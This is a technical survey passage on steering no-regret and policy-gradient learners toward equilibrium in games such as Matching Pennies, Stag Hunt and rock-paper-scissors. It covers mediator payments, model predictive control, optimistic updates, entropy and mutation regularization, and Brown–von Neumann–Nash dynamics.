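The second step is model predictive control, a standard engineering method. At each moment, the mediator uses the fitted polynomials to predict where the players will go under different sequences of payments. It chooses the sequence with the lowest total of three penalties: the squared distance from the target, the squared size of the payments, and the squared change from one payment to the next. It makes only the first payment, observes where the players went, and plans again.

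Because the mediator keeps replanning, its model needs to be accurate only over the planning period. The mediator can also keep payments within limits or steer the players away from particular strategies. In one Matching Pennies example with replicator learners, Canyakmaz and colleagues had the mediator guide the players to equilibrium while avoiding a region around one corner of the square of possible strategy pairs.

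This method solves a new optimisation problem at every step, whereas PPO trains a strategy in advance. Solving each problem is easy with two probabilities to track but gets harder as the game grows. Canyakmaz and colleagues leave larger systems to future work.

### Results in Matching Pennies

The main Matching Pennies experiment uses log-barrier learners instead of NPG learners. They also belong to the FTRL family, but their penalty is minus the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities. With two actions, their equation is

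x′ = x²(1 − x)² d / (x² + (1 − x)²)

Without payments, these learners also travel around closed loops. The expression ln[x(1 − x)] + 1/(2x(1 − x)) changes at a rate equal to row's current payoff, and the same expression with y in place of x changes at a rate equal to column's. The two payoffs sum to zero, so the sum of the two expressions is constant. No polynomial matches this learning rule exactly because its equation has a denominator, which makes it a fairer test of the fitting step than the replicator equation.

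In one run starting from (0.2, 0.6), the mediator fitted its model to six samples and then steered the players to the equilibrium. Canyakmaz and colleagues also ran the method from 100 starting points and compared it with two other ways of fitting the model. One was a small neural network with penalties for breaking the two conditions. The other, SINDYc, builds an equation from as few standard terms as possible and doesn't use the conditions. All three used the same kind of controller. The models in this comparison had 50 samples, so the 100 runs don't test how well the method works with six.

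| Model used by the controller | Row's average final error | Column's average final error | Average duality gap | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained polynomials (SIAR-MPC) | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.40 | 226 |
| Neural network with penalties | 0.213 | 0.188 | 0.80 | 269 |
| SINDYc | 0.271 | 0.290 | 1.12 | 3 billion |
| No steering, random point in the square | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |

The errors are distances from one half at the end of the simulation. In Matching Pennies, the duality gap is twice the sum of the two errors. The last row is a simple benchmark that the paper doesn't include.

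SIAR-MPC clearly beats the other two methods, but its average gap of 0.40 is still far from equilibrium. An opponent who knew a player's final strategy would win about 0.2 per round on average. The neural network is only a little better than picking a random point, and SINDYc is slightly worse, so the comparison is with two methods that barely work in this game.

The averages don't show whether most runs succeeded and a few failed badly, or whether nearly all stopped short. Slow starts may explain part of the error. Log-barrier learners adapt slowly near certainty, where x changes at a rate of about x² times d. In this experiment the payments can raise d to at most 3, so a player who starts at 0.01 needs more than 30 units of time to reach one half. The 100 starting points are spread evenly across the range of probabilities, so several lie close to an edge. Those runs would count as failures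 in a short simulation.

The mediator was also limited to payments of at most 1, in only three of the four cells of the payoff table. As a result, it can't produce one combination of pushes near half-and-half play, so it sometimes has to wait for the players' own motion to help. The description of these payments isn't entirely clear, because the formula gives both players the same payment but the text calls the resulting games zero-sum, which would require opposite payments.

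The cost column needs even more caution, because a mediator whose payments can't exceed 1 could not spend 3 billion points in a short simulation. The reported cost is probably the controller's own total of penalties, which can become very large when a bad model predicts impossible strategies. It is a poor measure of how much money steering takes, and it isn't comparable with the expected payments that Huang and colleagues count.

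Canyakmaz and colleagues also tested the method on 50 randomly generated two-by-two zero-sum games, each with a single equilibrium in which both players mix. Its average final errors were 0.027 for the row player and 0.044 for the column player, compared with 0.13 to 0.18 for the rival methods. The method's errors were much smaller than in the main experiment, so the large errors there don't seem typical of the method in games of this size.

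### Steering a chaotic game

Rock-paper-scissors is a harder problem because two replicator learners can behave chaotically in it. Canyakmaz and colleagues used a version in which the column player pays the row player 0.25 when they tie. In equilibrium, both players still choose each action a third of the time. The mediator fitted its model to 11 samples. It could adjust only four payments, each between −1 and 1, so it could impose fines as well as pay bonuses.

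The method brought the players to the equilibrium. Over 100 starting points, its average final errors in the probabilities were between 0.002 and 0.005, compared with 0.06 to 0.14 for the neural network and around 0.2 for SINDYc.

Chaos makes long-range prediction impossible, but the controller observes the players again before each payment, so it only has to predict a short way ahead. Near the target, its payments also counteract small errors before they grow.

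Errors were at least twenty times smaller in rock-paper-scissors, the chaotic game, than in Matching Pennies, and the learning rule is a likely reason. Rock-paper-scissors used replicator learners, whose equation is a polynomial, and the fitted models predicted their speeds almost perfectly. In Matching Pennies, which used log-barrier learners, the squared prediction errors were thousands of times larger. Replicator learners also leave the edges of the strategy space faster. For this method, a learning rule that is easy to model seems to matter more than whether play without incentives is regular or chaotic.

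### When the payments stop

Both studies judge the mediator by the players' strategies while it is still active. Neither reports what happens after it stops, although the players will start to cycle again unless they are exactly at the equilibrium.

Suppose the network trained by Huang and colleagues leaves each player 0.005 away from one half. With exact advantages and η = 0.1, simultaneous updates would return the players to the original orbit after roughly 800 updates. With very small steps, they would circle so close to the equilibrium that the cycling would hardly matter. The cycling would be wider after the average result in the log-barrier experiment, since two players who are each 0.1 away from one half would go on to circle between about 0.36 and 0.64.

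Neither Matching Pennies experiment includes sampling noise. Such noise keeps even damped learners wandering around the equilibrium, and a trained network or a planning controller might handle it better or worse than damping does.

### Larger games and hidden strategies

In all the zero-sum experiments, the mediator receives the players' exact probabilities and the target. Real agents may keep their policies private, and a mediator can't read a policy stored in a large neural network as a short list of probabilities.

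Huang and colleagues tested one way around this in a different game, a Stag Hunt on a three-by-three grid. Two agents earn 0.25 each if they reach the stag together, but only 0.1 each if they reach the hares together. An agent that reaches the hares alone gets 0.2, and the other gets nothing. Each agent uses PPO to train a neural network policy with thousands of parameters. The mediator's only input is recordings of recent play, 256 episodes per update, and it gives bonuses for reaching the stag or the hares. The agents settled on the hares without bonuses, but learned to hunt the stag when a trained mediator provided them.

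This shows that a mediator can sometimes steer neural-network agents without seeing inside them. But players are much easier to steer in Stag Hunt than in Matching Pennies, because they stay near the target once they get there. In the simple two-action version that Huang and colleagues also use, hunting becomes the better choice when the other player hunts with probability above two thirds. Once the mediator has pushed the players past that point, their own incentives lead them to the target. Canyakmaz and colleagues make the same distinction, and their results reflect it, with an average final error of about 0.0002 in Stag Hunt.

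Other researchers drop the assumption that the mediator knows the game. Widmer, Huang and He (2025), in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, note that most earlier work assumes either few agents or complete knowledge of the game. They design payments for very large populations whose rewards the mediator doesn't know at first. The mediator in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* doesn't know the players' payoffs either, and sees only the outcome of each round. Over T rounds, its average payment per round shrinks at least roughly as fast as T^(−1/8). This rate is slow, since halving the payment bound takes about 256 times as many rounds.

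The most useful missing experiment on cycling would combine the two tests by Huang and colleagues. Neural-network agents would play a game with only a mixed equilibrium, and the mediator would observe only their actions. The mediator would have to estimate the agents' probabilities from those actions while the probabilities were changing, and nothing in the game would hold the agents at the target.

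## What if the mediator does not know how the agents learn?

In the Matching Pennies test by Huang and colleagues, the mediator knew the players' learning rule. The planning method of Canyakmaz and colleagues instead estimates the rule from samples by constrained regression. A mediator may also know only a list of rules the agents could be using, or only that their regret per round vanishes. Its guarantees get weaker as it knows less, although some of this knowledge is unnecessary in Matching Pennies.

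### Learners from a known list

Huang and colleagues call agents Markovian if their next strategies depend only on their current strategies and rewards. The mediator has a finite list of possible learning rules, which must include the true one. It can simulate every rule as often as it likes, but it meets the real agents only once and can't reset them. It therefore has to identify their rule while steering them.

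If the mediator does not know the agents' learning rules, its payments should depend on everything it has observed, but this history soon becomes too long to use as an input. The mediator only needs the agents' current strategies and the probability of each possible learning rule given the history. It updates these probabilities, called the belief state, with Bayes' rule after every step. Huang and colleagues trained a mediator that takes the current strategies and the belief state as inputs.

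The test used the two-action Stag Hunt with NPG learners. The learning rate varied randomly from update to update, with a standard deviation of 0.3 around a mean of either 0.7 or 1.0, and the mediator didn't know which. A run succeeded if it ended within 0.01 of the target after 500 updates. For comparison, a second mediator assumed a mean of 0.7 and a third assumed 1.0.

| Mediator | Success, mean 0.7 | Cost, mean 0.7 | Success, mean 1.0 | Cost, mean 1.0 |
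|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes 0.7 | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Assumes 1.0 | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Uses beliefs | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A mediator that mistakes fast learners for slow ones overpays by almost half but still succeeds. If it mistakes slow learners for fast ones, it pays too little to make them converge on time and usually fails.

The belief-based mediator mostly avoids both problems, but with slow learners it still misses the target in 13% of runs. Imperfect training is a more likely explanation than a lack of information. The mediator can work out the learning rate of each update from the change in strategies, and after 30 such values, picking the likelier mean is wrong only about three times in a thousand.

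### Exploring before steering

When the list of possible learning rules is long, the mediator's belief state becomes unmanageable, so Huang and colleagues split the run into two phases. The mediator first chooses payments that help it identify the agents' learning rule, then steers the agents as if the most likely rule were the true one.

The test has ten agents with two actions each, and the mediator benefits only if all ten choose the same particular action. The agents have no payoffs of their own. Some are "avaricious", meaning they learn more slowly once their expected payment passes a threshold, so the mediator has to pay them for longer. Each agent's threshold is 0.25, 0.75 or infinite, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations.

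An avaricious agent behaves exactly like a normal one until its payment passes the threshold, so smaller payments can't distinguish the two. The trained exploration strategy identified the agents' types almost perfectly after 30 steps, while random payments took more than 300. After 30 steps of trained exploration, the mediator steered about as well as one that knew the types from the start, but 30 steps of random exploration left much larger steering gaps.

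Suppose that, whatever the agents' current strategies, some payment makes any two rules on the list produce clearly different responses. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed to identify the agents' rule then grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so a long list isn't a serious obstacle in itself. Identification is harder when two rules on the list respond almost identically for a long time and then diverge.

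None of these tests used a zero-sum game. Nor did the earlier grid-world Stag Hunt, in which the mediator saw only the agents' behaviour.

### Does the learning rule matter in Matching Pennies?

In Matching Pennies, the same payments work even if the mediator knows only that both players follow some FTRL rule in small steps. The mediator again pays each player for its less likely action, which lowers row's payoff difference between heads and tails by k(2x − 1) and column's by k(2y − 1).

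The recurrence theorem used a quantity G, in which each player's part changes at a rate equal to its current payoff minus what its equilibrium strategy would earn. The contributions from the game itself cancel, which leaves only those from the payments:

G′ = −(k/2)[(2x − 1)² + (2y − 1)²]

G therefore falls everywhere except at the equilibrium, and the players converge to it. This holds for the softmax, squared and log-barrier penalties, and when the two players use different ones. The mediator must see the players' strategies and know the target, but it doesn't need to know their penalties or learning rate. No single payment exceeds k.

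With finite steps, the learning rate affects where the players end up only if it is large. Near the equilibrium, this payment with k = 1 acts on NPG learners like the earlier damping with k = 0.5, which works for any learning rate below 0.8. A lower rate only makes the process longer and more expensive. The wrong learning rate did so much harm in the Stag Hunt test because the mediator had a deadline and was trying to spend as little as possible.

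Learners that slow down whenever their payoffs are high could still cause problems, because the game's contributions cancel only if the players' relative learning speed stays fixed.

### Learners with nothing in common but low regret

In the 2023 work on steering by Zhang and colleagues, the mediator needs to know only the game and an upper limit on each player's regret. Within that limit, the players may do anything, including working together against the mediator.

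The definition of success is also weaker. The average payment per round must go to zero, and so must the directness gap, which is the difference between the target and the average outcome over all rounds. The players' latest strategies don't have to converge.

For a pure equilibrium in a game with payoffs between 0 and 1, the mediator pays a player who chooses its target action a small bonus α, plus 1 more if another player has departed from the target. The target action is then better than any other action by at least α, whatever the other players do. Each departure therefore adds at least α to a player's regret, so if regret grows like √T, the number of departures can grow no faster than √T/α.

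A larger bonus reduces departures but costs more. The best balance is an α that shrinks like T^(−1/4), which makes the average payment and the directness gap shrink at the same rate. Total payments then grow like T^(3/4), more slowly than the number of rounds. The guarantee is weak over short runs. With two players and a regret of √T, the bounds on the average payment and the directness gap reach 0.1 only after about ten million rounds, although Zhang and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants.

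The proof that no fixed budget is enough uses a game with a good and a bad equilibrium, and players who stay at the bad one. Whenever the mediator offers enough to make them want to leave it, they switch for that round to strategies that earn them more than half a point in payments. A budget of B can pay for this at most 2B times, so the players spend almost all their time at the bad equilibrium while keeping their regret within the limit.

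### Why a mixed target is harder

Convergence on average is a strong result for a pure target. If the average probability of an action approaches 1, the probability must be close to 1 in almost every round, because no round can go above 1 to make up for a low one. An average of one half is much less informative, because players who cycle through the four cells of Matching Pennies match the equilibrium on average without ever mixing.

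No-regret learners in Matching Pennies meet this standard without a mediator. On average, each player chooses heads half the time, and both average payoffs go to zero, so the coins match half the time. Each of the four outcomes therefore occurs a quarter of the time, and the directness gap goes to zero even while the players cycle.

A lasting bonus on one action, which works for a pure target, would also draw the players away from a mixed one.

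In some games, payments that vanish on average can't make even the players' average play converge to a mixed target. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a game in which both players win 1 if their actions match and lose 1 if they differ. The mediator wants each player to choose each action with probability 1/2, which is the worst equilibrium for the players. In each round, the players choose an equilibrium of the game with payments, and a pure one if it exists. Without large payments, they match. To make a mismatch an equilibrium, the mediator must pay each player at least 2. Removing every pure equilibrium also takes large payments, which the players then collect part of the time.

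This proof doesn't carry over to Matching Pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. But no mediator with bounded payments can guarantee last-iterate convergence for every no-regret learner. Such a learner could always choose heads in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The first T rounds contain only about √T of these, so the extra regret per round goes to zero, yet its probability of heads never settles at one half.

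Advice avoids the problem because following a recommendation is a pure strategy, which a small bonus can favour. In Matching Pennies, the mediator can toss a separate fair coin for each player and recommend the result. Zhang and colleagues show that, with such advice, their guarantees for pure targets extend to mixed equilibria and to many correlated ones. The players follow the recommendation in almost every round, so the outcomes vary randomly from round to round.

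The randomness in the agents' play comes from the mediator's coin flips. The agents have learned to obey a signal, and the guarantee doesn't cover how they play without one. A developer who deploys such an agent has to give it a private fair coin, which is easy in Matching Pennies but harder in a large game, where the right recommendation depends on the situation.

### When payments can't fade away

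Payments can shrink to zero on average only if the target is some kind of equilibrium. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies a mediator that may choose any target. In its game, two players decide whether to invest without knowing if conditions are good or bad. The mediator knows the conditions and can send a public signal about them. For some versions of the game, the paper proves that neither signals alone nor signals with vanishing payments can make both players invest reliably.

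Suppose that when both players invest, each earns 2 in good conditions and loses 3 in bad ones, and that good and bad conditions are equally likely. Each player then loses 0.5 per round on average by investing, but would earn 0 by staying out. A no-regret player can't keep investing at that loss, so the mediator must pay each player at least 0.5 per round for as long as it wants them to invest.

Yorulmaz and colleagues give a higher figure, more than 3 per round in this example, because their payment makes investing worthwhile even in bad conditions. This figure is better understood as an amount that is always enough, though they call it a lower bound. If the mediator's signal carries no information, the players respond only to their average payoff, and any payment above 0.5 is enough.

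This limit doesn't affect half-and-half play in Matching Pennies, which is an equilibrium.

### Learning the payoffs while steering

The mediator may not know the players' payoffs either. It cannot measure a no-regret learner's payoffs by raising the bonus on one action until the learner switches to it, because the learner also responds to past payments. A learner with a regret of −K towards every action can do anything for about K rounds without exceeding its regret limit, so the mediator cannot infer its payoffs from its behaviour in those rounds.

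*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) solves this by setting up a second, zero-sum game between the mediator and the learner. The mediator chooses payments to make the learner's total reward as small as possible, while the learner tries to make it as large as possible. At equilibrium, the payments exactly cancel the differences between the learner's own payoffs. For instance, if column always played heads in Matching Pennies, the mediator would end up paying row 2 more on average for tails than for heads.

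The mediator also uses a no-regret algorithm, so the average payments converge even if the current ones cycle. Learning a whole game to within ε takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε² times a polynomial in the size of the game. Zhang and colleagues used this to build the first method for steering arbitrary no-regret learners without knowing their payoffs. After T rounds, its average result minus payments is within about T^(−1/4) of the best any mediator could achieve in the long run.

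*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* extends this to sequential games and uses a more direct measurement. To learn how much row prefers heads when column plays heads, the mediator pays column enough to keep it on heads in most rounds and offers row a bonus for tails. If row takes the bonus in at least three quarters of the rounds, the bonus is probably larger than row's preference for heads. If row takes it in at most a quarter, the bonus is probably smaller.

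Testing a bonus very close to the true difference can give an unclear result, so the mediator tests two different bonuses, at least one of which must give a clear result. Each pair of tests shrinks the range of possible values for the difference by at least a tenth. The tests are long because the learners may play badly for a while. If each learner's regret after t rounds is at most √t and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the first pair takes 9,216 rounds for each bonus.

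With high probability, the directness gap and the shortfall from the mediator's best equilibrium both shrink at least roughly as fast as T^(−1/4), which is faster than the rate for average payments. The mediator has to give recommendations because the target is a correlated equilibrium.

The method also needs learners that keep a separate learning state for each context, where a context is a label that the mediator shows them. When the mediator shows a new label, the learners start from a state that earlier payments haven't affected. The NPG learners in the running example have only one policy each and carry their log-odds from one test to the next, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. A neural network that takes the label as an input might separate the contexts only partly, because it uses the same weights for all of them.

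### Steering by playing

A player can also steer a learner through its own moves, without paying anything. Zhang, Du and Dong (2026), in *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, consider one player, the controller, who knows the learner's payoffs and chooses its own strategy freely. The learner follows FTRL in continuous time. They prove that the controller can move the learner from any interior strategy to any other exactly when two conditions hold:

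- The controller has a strategy that makes the learner indifferent between all its actions and that gives every one of the controller's own actions positive probability.
- The controller's strategies can change the learner's payoff differences in every possible direction. For a learner with n actions, this means that the payoff matrix has rank n − 1 once we subtract the average of each column.

When the first condition holds, the controller can keep the learner's strategy fixed or move it in either direction. Zhang and colleagues show that this condition can fail in a version of rock-paper-scissors where one kind of tie pays the learner 3. In that game, the controller's only strategy that makes the learner indifferent among its actions leaves one of the controller's own actions unused, so the controller cannot steer the learner to some strategies.

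Matching Pennies satisfies both conditions with column as the controller. Row is indifferent when column plays heads and tails with equal probability. The payoff matrix has rank 1, as required when row has two actions. Row's log-odds of playing heads change at the rate 2(2y − 1), where y is column's probability of playing heads. Column can therefore raise them by favouring heads, lower them by favouring tails, and hold them constant by playing both equally.

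In the running example, row starts with log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39. With η = 0.1, each round in which column always plays tails lowers them by 0.2. Column can do this for six rounds, play heads with probability 0.03 in the seventh, and then switch to a fair coin. This brings row to one half, where it stays. Column also wins about 2.5 points in the process, because it exploits row's bias towards heads. Column would lose points if it moved row away from one half.

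A learning column player would still favour tails when row reached one half, so row would continue past it.

Column can use the same approach without knowing which FTRL rule row follows, as long as it can see row's current strategy. It favours tails when row favours heads and heads when row favours tails, and it reduces its own bias as row's probability of heads approaches one half.

A third player, the controller, can steer two learners. In a game that Zhang and colleagues call Regulated Matching Pennies, the controller has three actions, each of which gives the learners a different zero-sum payoff table. If the controller mixes the three equally, the average table is ordinary Matching Pennies and the learners follow their usual loops. The loops help the controller because learners who drift away from a useful position always return to it. By varying its mix, the controller can bring a pair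 of replicator learners from any interior starting point to any other. If it brings them to half-and-half play, it can keep them there by mixing equally.

This is consistent with the earlier result that no timetable of payments can bring a whole range of starting points to the equilibrium. The controller chooses its moves for one known starting point, and a different start needs different moves.

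In the two-player version, the column player must stop learning while it steers, because NPG would keep moving it towards whichever action currently has the higher payoff. When play is sampled, the column player has to keep steering, because noise would restart the cycling if it began to learn again.

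## Could the learners be changed instead of paid?

A column player who knows how row learns can bring row's strategy to one half and keep it there, but only if column stops learning. Other repairs change only the update rule, and both players keep learning. None of these repairs needs a mediator, and one is the same as the damping payment.

### Responding to the next move

Finite NPG steps drift outwards because each player responds to its opponent's current strategy, which the opponent is about to leave. Suppose each player could respond to the strategy that its opponent will hold after the update. Near the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, this implicit update would be

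p_new = p + η q_new

q_new = q − η p_new

It divides the squared distance p² + q² by 1 + η², whereas the ordinary update multiplies it by 1 + η². The drift has the same size but points inwards.

Neither player knows the other's next strategy, so practical rules approximate it. An extragradient learner takes a trial step, works out its advantages there, then goes back and takes the real step using those advantages. This multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, at the price of two evaluations per update. An optimistic learner skips the trial step and guesses that payoffs will change as much in the next update as they did in the last one. It replaces the current advantage with twice the current advantage minus the previous one:

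p_new = p + η(2q − q_old)

q_new = q − η(2p − p_old)

After the first few updates, each update multiplies the squared distance by (1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2, or about 1 − η². With η = 0.1, looking ahead reduces the distance by about 1% per update, and the finite step increases it by about 0.5%. The distance therefore halves every 137 updates, almost exactly the rate at which it doubles under plain NPG. In the running example, D falls from 0.223 to about 0.13 over the first 70 updates.

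Smaller steps weaken the effect of optimism. With η = 0.01, the distance takes nearly 14,000 updates to halve, and in the small-step limit the players return to their closed loop. The rule also fails near the equilibrium for learning rates above about 0.58, where it overshoots.

If only row is optimistic, its pull almost exactly cancels the outward drift, and the players circle as they do when they take turns. Row can still pull both players inward on its own, but only if it looks further ahead, for instance by two updates.

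### The linear rate and its limits

Optimistic NPG is the same rule as optimistic multiplicative weights. Daskalakis and Panageas first proved that its current strategies converge, in *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018), for zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*, added a rate. For payoffs between −1 and 1 and a learning rate of at most 1/8, the KL distance after t updates is at most

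C(1 + C′)^(−t)

where C and C′ are positive constants that depend on the game. This is called a linear rate because the logarithm of the bound falls along a straight line. The proof shows that the distance shrinks by an amount tied to how far the players move, and that players far from equilibrium must move a lot.

Wei and colleagues found that the projected-gradient version needs no unique equilibrium and generally converged faster in their test on a random game with 32 actions per player. Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, proved that optimistic multiplicative weights also converges without a unique equilibrium, using an argument found with help from ChatGPT, but gave no rate. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, then proved a linear rate for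 optimistic and extragradient FTRL without assuming uniqueness, under a mild regularity condition. Their class of games includes every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium. The exponent in their bound is proportional to η²t, as the calculation for Matching Pennies would suggest.

A linear rate can still be very slow. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, an earlier paper by the same group (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026), shows that each update lowers the KL distance by an amount proportional to η² times the variance of the payoffs under the players' current strategies. Near a corner, a player almost always takes the same action, so this variance is tiny and progress nearly stops. If the equilibrium lies near a corner, the players spend much of their time there. For any number of updates, there is a two-by-two game in which learners who start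 from fair coins stay far from equilibrium throughout, with the errors in their two probabilities of heads adding up to at least a third. Matching Pennies is easy by comparison because its equilibrium is in the middle of the square.

Noise is a more serious problem for optimism in the running example. With one sampled opponent action per update, noise and finite steps together add 0.0081 to D per update on the running orbit, while looking ahead removes only about 0.0034.

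### An entropy bonus

Entropy measures how random a strategy is. For row it is −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x), which is largest for a fair coin. Developers often add τ times this quantity to a learner's objective, where τ is a positive weight, to keep it from settling on one action too early. The bonus changes row's payoff difference between heads and tails by −τp, so in the small-step limit

p′ = 2(2y − 1) − τp

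This is the equation for damping payments with k = τ, so the earlier proof of convergence still applies. With τ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the distance again halves about every 15 updates. The only difference is that nobody pays the learner, because the bonus exists only in its training objective.

The bonus pulls towards a fair coin, so like the damping payments it misses the equilibrium of most other games. Perolat and colleagues illustrate the problem with a biased version of Matching Pennies in which row wins 10 when both players choose tails. Both players' equilibrium probability of heads is then 11/13, or about 0.846. With the bonus, the players come to rest where

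13y − 11 = τp and 11 − 13x = τq

Solving these equations for different weights gives the following resting points.

| Weight of the bonus, τ | Row's heads | Column's heads | Duality gap in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the equilibrium) | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.765 | 0.892 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.902 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.431 | 0.632 | 3.19 |

With either of the small weights, the column player's strategy ends up further from 50/50 than it is at equilibrium. The column player has its own pull towards 50/50, but its response to the row player's error is stronger.

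The obvious remedy is to shrink τ during training, but this requires shrinking the learning rate too, because a weak bonus can't otherwise offset the drift from finite steps. Learning then becomes very slow. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Nash Policy Gradient*, add that noise in the gradient estimates can overwhelm a weak bonus, making the players cycle again or even diverge.

### Moving the reference

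A better remedy keeps the bonus strong but changes the strategy it pulls towards. If p₀ is the row player's reference log-odds, the term −τp becomes −τ(p − p₀). Each time play settles, Perolat and colleagues make the players' current strategies the new reference. In the biased game with τ = 1, successive rounds end at these points.

| Round | Row's heads | Column's heads | KL distance to equilibrium | Duality gap |
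|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.53 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.902 | 0.092 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.835 | 0.915 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.879 | 0.874 | 0.008 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.869 | 0.839 | 0.002 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.849 | 0.834 | 0.0006 | 0.17 |

The KL distance falls every round, but the duality gap more than doubles in the third. Row has overshot its equilibrium probability of 0.846, and in this game row loses five and a half times as much from an error above that value as from an equal error below it. A developer who tracked only the gap might stop training at the wrong moment.

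The distance falls because, at the resting point, p − p₀ equals 1/τ times the payoff difference at the new strategies. Each round is therefore a single implicit update with a learning rate of 1/τ. Optimism approximates such an update with one easily computed guess, while a moving reference carries it out properly over many ordinary updates.

Yu and colleagues proved that, if each round runs until the players settle, the distance to any equilibrium shrinks in every round and the players converge to an equilibrium. Unlike the earlier proof by Perolat and colleagues, theirs doesn't require all the equilibria to be interior. Their practical algorithm adds a KL penalty toward a reference policy to any standard policy-gradient method, and replaces the reference with the current policy after a fixed number of updates. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this version, which may stop each round early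 and weights the penalty by how often play reaches each situation. On standard benchmark games, the algorithm was about as hard to exploit as earlier model-free methods, or harder, and it earned higher ratings in Battleship and no-limit Texas hold'em.

### Mutation

Biologists have their own version of this pull. In a population with mutation, a small share of offspring switch type at random. Abe, Sakamoto and Iwasaki (2022), in *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games*, add the same term to FTRL. With mutation rate μ and a fair coin as the reference, row's equation in Matching Pennies becomes

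x′ = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1) + μ(½ − x)

In log-odds, the new term is −μ sinh p, where sinh p is (e^p − e^(−p))/2. When the probability of heads is close to one half, this is nearly −μp, so mutation acts much like an entropy bonus of the same weight. Near certainty, mutation is much stronger. At x = 0.99 the entropy pull is 4.6τ and the mutation pull is 49.5μ. The stronger pull gets a stuck learner moving quickly, but with a finite step it can overshoot. With μ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, a single update takes a player from playing heads with probability 0.999 to almost never playing it.

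Abe and colleagues proved that the small-step dynamics approach a resting point exponentially fast, and that the duality gap there is at most 2μ. To remove the remaining bias, they also copy the current strategies into the reference from time to time, though their convergence proof is for a fixed reference. In their simulations where players saw only their own payoffs, mutation still led to clear convergence, but neither plain nor optimistic FTRL converged.

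### A rule with no pull at all

Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics are a classical model from evolutionary game theory. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, brought them into multi-agent learning because they converge in zero-sum games without any bonus or reference to tune. Each action's probability grows by its advantage if that is positive, and all probabilities then shrink in proportion to make room. For row in Matching Pennies,

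x′ = 2(1 − x)²(2y − 1) when column favours heads

x′ = 2x²(2y − 1) when column favours tails

The corresponding factor in the replicator equation is x(1 − x). Compared with that, a row player at 0.8 moves four times as fast towards tails and only a quarter as fast towards heads. The losing player is the one moving towards one half, so it adapts faster, and the pair spirals inwards as it does under Maynard Smith's variant of the replicator equation.

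Progress can be measured by Γ = (a² + b²)/2, where a and b are the positive advantages of the two players' better actions. In Matching Pennies, Γ falls at the rate a³ + b³. Starting from (0.8, 0.5), the duality gap a + b is therefore at most 2/(t + 2.36) after time t. This convergence is far slower than the exponential convergence of an entropy bonus, because the inward pull weakens as the advantages shrink. With a fixed step size, the outward drift eventually overcomes this pull, and at η = 0.1 the players would keep circling at a distance of about 0.03 from equilibrium. Zhang and Stella therefore let the step size shrink, and prove that Γ then falls at least as fast as t^(−2/3) when there is no noise.

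With noise of standard deviation σ, their guarantee only brings the error down to a floor proportional to σ. For two actions, Γ ends up no higher than about 0.71σ. The floor arises because the rule ignores negative advantages, so nothing offsets the times when a worthless action looks good by chance. This pulls the learners towards playing every action, much as mutation does. The pull helps in ordinary Matching Pennies. In the biased game, with one sampled opponent action per update and small steps, it moves the resting point from (0.846, 0.846) to about (0.42, 0.74), where the duality gap is 2.1. So although the rule needs no regularization, noise can bring back the same bias.

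Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics have an advantage when the game changes. Zhang and Stella varied the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors continuously during training. Brown–von Neumann–Nash learners stayed close to the moving equilibrium, while regularized replicator learners, whose moving reference is always somewhat out of date in such a game, swung widely around it.

### What happens in larger games

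Researchers have developed many specialized methods for games with hidden information, partly because they expected ordinary policy gradient to cycle. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) compared four of these methods, including one developed from Perolat and colleagues' moving reference, with generic policy-gradient methods. They made over 7,000 training runs with 350 settings on five games, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The games have between about 6 and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart, but the researchers could still compute exactly how exploitable each final policy was. None of the four specialized methods outperformed the generic ones.

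This doesn't contradict the theory of cycling, because the generic methods weren't plain policy gradient. They limited the size of each update and rewarded randomness. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, penalizes the KL divergence from a reference policy with weight α. In Matching Pennies with a fair coin as the reference, its update is

p_new = (p + η × payoff difference) / (1 + ηα)

which is damping again. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons used too little entropy, since the amount that works in these games is larger than developers normally use for a single agent. Their result suggests that strong, well-tuned damping gets most of the benefit in practice and that removing its bias matters less. The results for *Nash Policy Gradient* point the other way, but that method is also ordinary policy gradient with a strong penalty, so the disagreement is only about the last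 step.

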